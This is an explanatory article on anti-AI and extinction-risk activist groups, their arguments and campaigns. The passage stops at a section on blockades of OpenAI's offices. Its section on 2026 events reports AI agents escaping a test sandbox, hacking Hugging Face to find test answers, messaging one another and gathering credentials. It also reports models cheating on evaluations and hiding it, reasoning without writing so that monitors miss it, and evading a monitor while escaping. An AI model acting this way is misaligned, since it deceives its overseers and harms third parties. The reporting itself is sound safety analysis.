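# Anti-AI activism and the "AI doomer" movements: their beliefs, their campaigns and the attacks on robotaxis

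## Who the anti-AI groups are and how they differ

Anti-AI activism is protest against building or using artificial intelligence. It became a street movement in 2023, and its main centres are San Francisco and London. The best-known groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, formed because their founders feared that AI could kill everyone or escape human control. Other people march because they expect to lose work, dislike surveillance or oppose a data centre planned near their home. In San Francisco and Los Angeles, people have also blocked, smashed and burned self-driving taxis, known as robotaxis. Most of the known attacks on robotaxis came from people who had no known tie to PauseAI or Stop AI and whose motives, where known, were different. News reports often treat the protests and attacks as one revolt, but the evidence so far does not support that.

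### The label "AI doomer"

An "AI doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In the 2000s, "doomer" meant a person who expected dwindling oil to bring down industrial society, and around 2018 it became the name of a gloomy cartoon character on internet message boards. People who worry about AI already used the term "p(doom)" for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or something close to it.

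Today, mostly critics use the word "doomer". In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. Weiss-Blatt applies the word to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and argues that talk like his can radicalise anxious young followers even when it contains no call to violence. The Dossier used "AI Doomer" in a headline about Humans First, an American campaign for AI regulation, and alleged that rich donors had manufactured the campaign.

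A few of the people called "doomers" have embraced the language. Liron Shapira, who helped Holly Elmore of PauseAI US run an early protest, calls his talk show *Doom Debates*. Others want a different word, such as "AI notkilleveryoneist", which one commenter prefers in the replies to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Stop AI has been moving away from both the term and the tone. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) quotes Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the group's organisers, as saying that it does not want its message "to be all doom".

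Some of these groups and their supporters also object to the label "anti-AI". When the newsletter Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* in November 2025, PauseAI supporters complained in the comments that they were "anti-AGI", which they called completely different. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks. Transformer amended the article to make clear that not all of the groups oppose all AI. The British group Pull the Plug states in *About Us* that its members are "not against tech" and are not "anti-AI". The term is therefore only a loose heading for everyone covered here. "Extinction-risk groups" is a fairer name for PauseAI, Stop AI and others that act mainly because they fear AI could kill everyone.

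### From an open letter to the street

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed it, including Elon Musk. That May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, left Google to warn about the technology. Weeks later, as Morgan recounts, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind acknowledged that the risk of extinction from AI belonged in the same category as the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept building AI.

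Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, organized protests in support of the letter's demand. He had become worried about AI after reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and in May 2023 he put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. The group's first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*.

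PauseAI wants to pause the training of more capable general-purpose AI until there are binding international safety standards. PauseAI Global (2026) sets out that condition in its charter and adds that it does not want AI development to stop permanently. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, the group's chief executive, describe the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe that they would drop if they found a better one. They argue that a movement needs a single clear demand and cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options".

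At a conference PauseAI held in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes begin their case for a movement with this conversation. They conclude that politicians have heard the argument about extinction and lack only voters who care about it. They see PauseAI's job as getting voters to care and making those voters visible, and the group leaves drafting policy to others.

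PauseAI is still a small organisation. In 2025 it counted over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. By October 2026 it had groups in 17, according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine site, reposted. According to the same report, volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week that autumn after OpenAI's software agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic with a warning that superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks) could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Signing up takes little effort, and nobody has yet reported how many of these people stayed.

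Da Rui and Fournes put the group's total budget since 2023 at under $600,000 and expected what remained to run out in October 2026. They were asking for donations at the time and had reason to stress thrift, but the sum is tiny by the industry's standards. Goldman reports that the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 letter, is now PauseAI's largest funder.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI, despite the shared name. Its founder and director, Holly Elmore, has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare. PauseAI US also wants an international treaty to pause frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems, but it expects to do most of its good by making milder safety measures look reasonable by comparison. Its finances have been shaky. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, Elmore (2024) appealed for donations after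 a fund that had previously supported the group gave it nothing in its main round. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a $200,000 grant to the group (*PauseAI US*, 2026).

In 2026 the international PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US. The two groups disagreed about how harshly to criticize people, which both would call a matter of principle. Elmore often condemns AI researchers by name, including some who work on safety, and PauseAI's statement treated attacks on people's character as a breach of its commitment to non-violence. Yudkowsky thought the international group had good grounds to withdraw its endorsement, though he did not endorse all of its reasoning. Other commenters on LessWrong found it absurd to count criticism of someone's character as violence, and one argued that Elmore's harshness lets everyone else speak more plainly. One reader of da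 Rui and Fournes's appeal pointed out that the public will keep crediting and blaming each group for what the other does until one of them changes its name.

### The split over breaking the law

Stop AI came out of an earlier, simpler quarrel within PauseAI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who met through the group, wanted to use civil disobedience, meaning open, non-violent law-breaking by protesters who accept arrest. PauseAI refused. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. A PauseAI US statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* gives examples of what the two had in mind, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Morgan, who went hiking with Reichstadter, tells the same story from his side, so at least the cause of the split is undisputed. The two men founded Stop AI in 2024.

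Reichstadter was already an experienced protester. In 2022 he had gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Stop AI later blockaded OpenAI's offices, which led to arrests and a trial.

PauseAI would let development resume once someone can show it is safe, but Stop AI, the newer group, wants a permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence. In a 2025 appeal to supporters, reproduced in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, Stop AI called on the American government to shut down OpenAI and every other company building AGI.

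The two groups disagree about which protest tactics work. Stop AI says on its website that non-violent movements can win quickly once enough people join. Its model is the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, whose members blocked roads and went to jail for it. Fournes told the Guardian that such tactics are "extremely counterproductive" because they provoke what he calls an immune response and let AI companies dismiss the whole movement as criminals. PauseAI therefore sets strict rules for its volunteers. PauseAI US has them sign a promise to stay non-violent and obey the law, counts property damage as violence, and forbids trespassing and blocking doors.

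In their appeal, Fournes and da Rui borrow a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American strategist of social movements, who held that a lasting movement needs four kinds of people: citizens, reformers who work inside institutions, organisers who build a majority, and rebels who force an issue onto the agenda. They claim the organiser's role for PauseAI and accept that rebels are useful, but they refuse to ally with anyone whose tactics might undermine them. This may be consistent, since a group can benefit from rebels without allying with them. Students of protest call the change that radicals cause in support for moderates the "radical flank effect". It can raise or lower that support, and Fournes expects it to lower it in this case.

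PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded. Transformer found that PauseAI had organised a protest with Kirchner in 2024, which is consistent with that claim if the protest came before the break. Since then Stop AI has quarrelled with most of the people who share its fears. At a 2025 conference of effective altruists, whose movement funds much AI safety research, a Stop AI protester took the stage and swore at the speaker and the audience. The writer Émile Torres, one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters, is also among the fiercest critics of effective altruism.

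Stop AI has changed somewhat since its founding, and both founders were gone by the end of 2025. The group says it removed them, but Morgan writes that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes. The group expelled Kirchner after an alleged assault on Matthew Hall, the newly elected leader, who goes by Yakko. Hall thought that frightened people shut down, and under him Stop AI began to talk about jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons as well as extinction. Kaufmyn told Morgan that for her the cause is "really about being anti-establishment, being anti-fascist". By April 2026 the group had five co-leaders. It seems never to have been large. In 2025 it regularly met two evenings a week, once at a bar in San Francisco and once at a bar in Berkeley.

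### Lobbyists, disrupters and a march

ControlAI shares the fear of extinction and holds no demonstrations. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up that Connor Leahy runs, and it works on politicians and through advertising. It once hired a blimp to fly over an international AI summit. Its main success, in Transformer's judgement, is getting members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk. ControlAI too is rude about the older AI safety world, and has spent several hundred words of its published strategy attacking Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the newsletter discloses.)

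Pull the Plug is the newest of the groups and has different roots. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped found Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025. It launched in January 2026. The group wants the government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then make decisions that bind ministers. It does not ask for a pause or a ban. British campaigners have asked for such assemblies before, on climate and on the economy, mostly without success.

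The October 2026 Guardian report, citing the organisers, said Pull the Plug had about 300 members, most of them between 20 and 40, and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian summary, repeats these details and credits the Guardian. The group also seeks money from members, foundations and the public. It describes itself as non-violent and favours direct action, meaning protest that itself disrupts its target, lawfully or not. In the autumn of 2026, four members planned to disrupt a London hotel dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. They unfurled a banner and shouted before they were physically removed. One was a 28-year-old bartender who had never done anything like it before.

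Stop the AI Race is the name of a protest in San Francisco in March 2026. Stop AI took part in it.

| Group | Origin | Size and money | Demand | Permitted tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Joep Meindertsma, Utrecht, May 2023 | Groups in 17 countries; under $600,000 in three years, with the Future of Life Institute as largest funder | A pause on frontier AI under a binding treaty | Lawful protest, lobbying |
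| PauseAI US | Holly Elmore | $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute in 2026 | A pause by international treaty | Lawful protest, lobbying |
| Stop AI | Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, 2024 | Five co-leaders in April 2026 | A permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence | Non-violent civil disobedience |
| ControlAI | Offshoot of Conjecture, 2023 | A professional campaign without street protests | Binding limits on the most powerful AI | Lobbying, advertising |
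| Pull the Plug | Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken, late 2025 | About 300 members; an anonymous funder in the AI industry | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Marches, non-violent disruption |

### Opponents with other reasons

A good deal of the anger at AI has nothing to do with extinction, and in California much of that anger is directed at robotaxis. These are driverless cars that passengers hail with a phone app. A computer steers and brakes using data from cameras, radar and laser sensors. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and opened them to the general public in both cities in 2024. Amazon's company Zoox carries passengers in San Francisco in small, box-shaped vehicles without a steering wheel. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival there until October 2023, when California suspended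 its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors later gave up the robotaxi business. The software in these cars does little besides drive, so it is very different from the general-purpose systems that PauseAI wants to halt.

Professional drivers object to robotaxis because the cars take their fares, and unions have taken up the complaint. San Francisco's anti-car activists want fewer cars in the city, with or without human drivers. One such group, Safe Street Rebel, became known for putting traffic cones on robotaxis.

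Critics of surveillance and military AI form another group. Dozens of them stood outside OpenAI's developers' conference in San Francisco in the autumn of 2026, some in killer-robot costumes. The Los Angeles Times' *At the epicenter of AI* describes signs reading "No Killer Robots for ICE", the American immigration police, and demands for an end to AI surveillance, autonomous weapons and soaring rents. These protesters fear what governments and companies are doing with AI now. Their objections don't depend on a belief in superintelligence, and pausing AI development at today's systems would not resolve most of their complaints.

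Data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, have drawn in people who might never otherwise attend a protest. Action to Protect Rural Scotland is a hundred-year-old charity that used to focus on green-belt land. Companies plan at least 21 data centres in Scotland, and the charity's list of supporters has grown from 400 to 4,000. Its director, Kat Jones, calls the effort "a campaign of nerds" whose supporters study cooling systems and the power grid and request official documents. Fournes thinks a building, unlike software, gives people something solid to oppose.

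The most radical activists want to get rid of modern technology altogether. Anti-Tech Resistance, a group that began in France, wants the whole industrial system dismantled, of which AI is only one part. Mauro Lubrano, a scholar of anti-technology extremism, warned in Goldman's article against lumping campaigners for regulation or a pause together with those who would destroy technology by force. Far-left and anarchist groups have claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany over climate and AI, but no one has tied those attacks to PauseAI or Stop AI.

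### Where the circles overlap

The groups are harder to tell apart at protests than in their stated positions. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) describes a march through London on 28 February 2026 by Pull the Plug, PauseAI and the youth group Mad Youth Organise. The charity Global Action Plan supported the march and was coordinating demonstrations against data centres that same weekend. The reporter for Transformer met illustrators who accused AI companies of stealing their work and a computer scientist who feared extinction, and heard many concerns about water. Fournes told the marchers that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". He has a low opinion of disruptive tactics but still shared a platform with a group that uses them.

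Pull the Plug's next big London march, on 5 December 2026, had even broader support. Amnesty International, the Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK backed it, according to Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), and opponents of data centres joined it. The marchers demanded regulation, and one of their banners read "Stop AI before it stops us".

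Some of the overlap is in membership. Several Pull the Plug activists came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and members of Extinction Rebellion have been mentoring Stop AI. Kaufmyn met Stop AI's founders at a protest in support of Palestine. Even PauseAI, which works hardest to stay on one subject, attracts people with other concerns. In the comments under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia guessed that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks and grievances. This is one man's estimate for one small chapter, but he volunteered it against his own interest, in a discussion about whether PauseAI might turn into a general anti-AI movement, and he granted that the danger was real. His chapter responds by repeatedly steering politicians and journalists back to extinction.

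Organisations also overlap in the statements they sign. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, carries the logos of PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute beside those of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The logos of the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America also appear. Signing the same declaration ties these groups only loosely, and none of them adopted another's tactics by doing so.

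The extinction-risk groups and the campaign against robotaxis are known to have overlapped only once. In January 2026, Stop AI was listed as an endorser of a lawful protest at a Waymo depot.

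## Why some activists think AI could kill everyone

PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI all fear a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. The fullest popular account of that fear is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has studied the problem for about two decades. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares were worried about an AI that could out-think all of humanity put together, not any system that existed when they wrote. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* gives a shorter version of the same argument.

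### The argument step by step

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they may well succeed. MIRI, in *The Problem*, points out that the leading companies openly aim for AI that can do anything a human can do, and argues that progress will not stop there. Go programs went in about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Much of the worry concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Evolution could not easily enlarge the human brain, because babies have to fit through the birth canal. Giving an AI ten times the computing power can be a matter of connecting ten times as many chips.

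2. Training does not reliably fix what a system aims at. Engineers do not write a chatbot's behaviour line by line. They start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and an automatic process nudges these up or down, over and over, until good answers become likely. The result works, but nobody can tell from the weights what the system will do in a situation it has never met. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". They also expect training to produce something like wants. A system that succeeds at long tasks has to keep steering towards a result past whatever gets in the way, and in that sense the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win. The difficulty is getting the right wants. The book's main comparison, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) retells, is with evolution. Evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich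 food, but what those people acquired was a taste for sweetness, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. An AI that learns to please its trainers might likewise pick up some stand-in for pleasing them, and the difference would show only once it had the power to act on it.

3. Almost any aim gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Philosophers and AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to driving: people have all sorts of destinations, but nearly everyone needs to stop for fuel. A system that people have switched off cannot pursue its aim, and a system whose aim they have rewritten will no longer pursue the old one. Computers, money and energy help with nearly everything. People might also build a second superintelligence,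 which would be a rival. None of this requires an instinct for survival or any hatred of humans. Most people wish orangutans well and clear their forests anyway. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

4. A much more capable system would win the conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares liken humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They do not claim to know how the machine would win, only that it would, just as anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a human without predicting its moves. MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, and so get through about two hundred years of thinking in a week. (It concedes that experiments would slow them down.) Such a system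 would not need a body to begin with, since it could hack computers or pay people to act for it. One chatbot with an account on X asked for money to hire a server, and by the time of the book it held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

5. Competition keeps any one company from stopping. If a cautious company halts, a less cautious one takes its place, so even executives who accept the danger have a reason to keep building. MIRI therefore puts little hope in voluntary restraint and wants governments to stop everyone at once.

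MIRI also argues that the usual remedy of trial and error may fail. A system too weak to take over has good reason to behave well whatever its aims, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what those aims are. The first real test would come when the system was strong enough to take over, and if it did, humanity could not learn from the failure.

### From the steps to a p(doom)

A p(doom) can come from a gut feeling. It can also come from putting a probability on each step, assuming that the earlier ones have already happened, and multiplying. Here are two imaginary people doing that, with the steps in the order in which the events would occur:

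| Step | Worried person | Doubtful person |
|---|---|---|
| Companies learn how to build superintelligence | 95% | 80% |
| Nobody stops them from building it | 90% | 60% |
| It ends up with aims its makers did not intend | 90% | 40% |
| Those aims lead it to seek resources and resist shutdown | 95% | 60% |
| It wins, and people die out | 95% | 40% |
| All five together | 69% | 5% |

The doubtful person finds none of the steps absurd and thinks three of them more likely than not, yet ends up with a figure about a fourteenth of the other's, because moderate disagreements compound across the steps. If the doubtful person came to agree completely about unintended aims and raised that estimate from 40% to 90%, the total would still reach only about 10%.

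The method has its own biases. Someone who splits the story into fifteen steps instead of five will tend to get a smaller number, because few people are willing to give all fifteen steps a 99% chance. The steps may also be linked, so that if one happens, the others become more likely. And the calculation leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to make a plague.

Published figures also differ because people are answering different questions. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90%, but only if governments don't respond aggressively soon. Someone who expects a treaty could accept that figure and still have a low p(doom). One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* complains that people constantly mistake conditional estimates for forecasts of what will happen. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone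 Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares express misgivings about assigning a p(doom) at all.

In the replies to *The Problem* on LessWrong, one critic thinks an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level AI before it became clearly superintelligent.

Most estimates in circulation predate the events of 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI quotes, once called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable number, and in April 2024 he put the existential threat at more than 50%. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, gave a range of 10% to 90% in 2023. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gives 90% to 99%, according to the forum post *p(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*. Yann LeCun, like Hinton a pioneer of the field, is at the low end of PauseAI's published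 list and thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. The list also includes a study in which specialists put the risk of extinction at 3% and that of an AI catastrophe at 12%, so estimates can differ fourfold depending on which disaster they cover. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts such figures by the reasoning behind them and warns against comparing them directly.

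Activists are most comfortable quoting an average estimate of the risk. In *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, PauseAI reports that AI researchers on average see a 14% chance of very bad outcomes such as extinction, and asks whether anyone would board a new plane if its engineers gave it a 14% chance of crashing. The median answers in 2023 were lower, between 5% and 10% according to PauseAI's own list. Few people would board at 5% either, so the comparison still holds. Its weakness is that AI researchers have no record of superintelligences to calculate from, whereas aircraft engineers have a long record of crashes and test flights.

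### What happened in 2026

Activists had to argue mostly from analogies until July 2026, when AI models broke out of a test at OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company was testing the hacking skills of several models inside sealed-off virtual computers, with weaker safeguards than the versions its customers use. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. Agents that got stuck found flaws in the surrounding software, reached the internet, left one another messages and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

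The agents kept attacking another company's servers for days. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read the test's published code and reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the attacks did not raise their scores.

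This is good evidence that training can produce behavior its designers did not want. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment during an earlier training run and that the training may have reinforced the habit. In a small case of instrumental convergence, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

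The intrusion is much weaker evidence about extinction. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* quotes Hugging Face's view that it was an attempt to cheat a test. OpenAI blames cheating for reward, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals, and does not mention any wish to survive or to hurt people. Some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join in. OpenAI, which is assessing its own failure, also estimates that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up would have made such break-ins more than a hundred times rarer, and that its current monitoring, if used on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Two research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents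 hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of the training in May and June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's word.

People who accept the argument can fairly answer that a machine attacking a stranger's servers for a test score is close to what they had in mind, since they never predicted malice. But people noticed the machine in July and stopped it, and the incident leaves open whether such a machine could defeat people who had noticed it.

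OpenAI's models are not the only ones that cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, put five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. Stronger models did not cheat more than weaker ones, and AISI attributed the differences mainly to how developers had trained them. Activists can cite the fact that all five models cheated, but their opponents can reply that if training explains the differences, developers can improve it.

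The second event was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which he announced on 8 September in posts on X that more than 100 million people saw. Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), his main worry was recursive self-improvement.

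Sceptics often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. Coxon's resignation is hard to explain that way. He told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his, though he still owned a stake in OpenAI. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe in the danger. He did not reveal a new experiment or a hidden accident, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he feared that it would have to. His resignation is therefore evidence of what some insiders believe, but little evidence of whether they are right. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) adds that Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of giving AI the aims its makers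 intend) shared some of Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for superintelligence.

The third piece of evidence, which may matter more, is AISI's finding that several of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, reported on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Developers commonly monitor a model by having another AI read its written reasoning and check its actions, which works less well if the model can think without writing. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The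 limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of its test runs in which it refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. The models were following instructions, and AISI has no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

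The finding is still relevant to the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI's main reassurance afterward was that reading the agents' reasoning would have exposed them in time, which will be less reassuring if later models write down less of their reasoning.

### Objections, and the case for and against a pause

Many critics accept that AI is dangerous but think the argument relies on a series of guesses. Kraus finds that the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would win, or what people will do in the meantime. He points out that evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineers who could stop it, run tests and change the design. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* looks for flaws in each step of the argument. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, three philosophers reviewing the literature, treat the danger of power-seeking AI and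 the prediction of runaway self-improvement as separate arguments, so a reader can doubt one and accept the other. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains of "premises that aren’t fully explained".

MIRI replies that not knowing the details is no reason for comfort. A person who buys a lottery ticket does not have a 50% chance of winning just because there are two possible outcomes, and in MIRI's view most of the possible outcomes of building advanced AI are bad. *Book Review*, which is sympathetic, accepts that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, but adds "(probably)". Kraus himself grants that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. That seems enough to justify serious precautions, but it does not support an estimate of 90%.

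Kraus found it hard to believe that investigators in the book's fictional takeover would keep blaming human hackers for what a rogue AI had done. *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (Galetti, 2026) reports that in July, Hugging Face announced an attack by unknown intruders with the abilities of a government. People did fail to recognise the attacker at first, but they identified it as an AI within days. OpenAI then isolated the model and delayed the company's most advanced training runs, a stronger response than anyone manages in the story.

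Other opponents of AI think talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that people suffer now. Skye Gunasekaran, an AI researcher whom Marketplace met at a San Francisco picnic about slowing AI down, saw plenty of reasons for caution "without even talking about the end of the world", including hacking and attempts to build weapons. Activists usually answer that one can worry about both. Yeni Şafak reported that a marcher at a PauseAI protest in London called cyber security a massive issue and extinction a further one. MIRI argues that the machinery for halting AI development would also help in smaller emergencies. The two concerns are compatible in principle, but these groups have little time and money to divide between them.

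Governments are most persuaded by the objection that a pause would hand the lead to a rival. As Huamani notes, the Trump administration has been keen to beat China in AI. A country that stopped alone would fall behind. MIRI replies that the lead isn't worth having, because nobody who builds a superintelligence with present methods will be able to use it as a weapon. It argues that the machine will kill everybody, including its makers, whether those makers are democrats or dictators.

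That answer depends on alignment failing. If failure is nearly certain, the race has no winner and stopping is in each country's own interest. But a government that puts the chance of failure at 5%, and fears what its rival would do with a working superintelligence, can reasonably decide to keep going. This is why activists ask for an agreement that binds everyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares want it to include monitoring of most high-performance AI chips worldwide. Governments are far from such an agreement. Galetti writes that American and Chinese officials met in September 2026 to prepare talks between their presidents about a communication channel for AI concerns. Coxon thought the fear of rivals had become part of the problem, and said "excessive paranoia of China" helped to justify pushing ahead.

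AI companies and many safety researchers make another argument against a pause, which is that they need capable models to learn how to make such models safe. Kraus says perhaps the best reason for optimism is that researchers could use each generation of AI to study and secure the next. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI could help people understand the inner workings of these systems. But they think an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans could not tell its good solutions from its bad ones. They compare tests on weak systems to tests on Earth of a spacecraft bound for Mars.

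Kraus replies that they never show why there should be such a sharp break between AI that is safe to study and AI that can kill everyone. If capabilities rise gradually, the step-by-step method keeps working. Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI learned a good deal about its safeguards that it could not have learned from a weaker model. But it learned this by accident and to another company's detriment, after an internal team had seen some of the warning signs in late May. A pause would give researchers time to study the models they already have, but it would not give them the next model to study, and nobody knows whether alignment needs the time or the newer model more.

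### Why the same fear leads to different demands

Activists' demands depend largely on their views about alignment. PauseAI thinks it may be solvable, so it wants a conditional pause. MIRI is more doubtful but doesn't rule out a solution. It wants a worldwide halt until scientists agree that superintelligence would not destroy humanity, which it thinks could take several generations of researchers. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch" in which governments would track the hardware and confine advanced AI work to a few supervised sites, so that they could shut it all down if they chose to. ControlAI wants countries to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, which makes most sense to people who believe either that no proof of safety will ever be good enough or that nobody has the right to take the risk.

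Individual activists vary just as much. The organiser of the picnic that Marketplace visited chose a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping that people from the two companies might meet there and work out a deal. One guest, Matthew Khoriaty, wanted heavy regulation and legal liability, and compared AI companies to people who keep dangerous animals. Another, Elliot Callender, wanted advanced AI development to stop completely because he expected that a superhuman system would need to escape only once.

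All of these people want to stop or control the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI. Robotaxis have little to do with that, since nobody in this debate expects driving software to become superintelligent or resist being switched off. The nearest connection is that Waymo's owner, Alphabet, also owns Google DeepMind, so someone could conceivably attack a car to hurt an AI company. But wrecking a car would not affect Google DeepMind's researchers, chips or data centres, which are what the extinction argument gives people a reason to worry about.

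## The blockades of OpenAI and Anthropic and the first jail sentence

Stop AI has targeted the companies that train AI models. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices several times between October 2024 and February 2025, and continued after prosecutors charged some of them. The February blockade led to a jury trial and, in August 2026, to what was probably the first jail sentence served for protesting against AI.

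### A locked door on a Saturday

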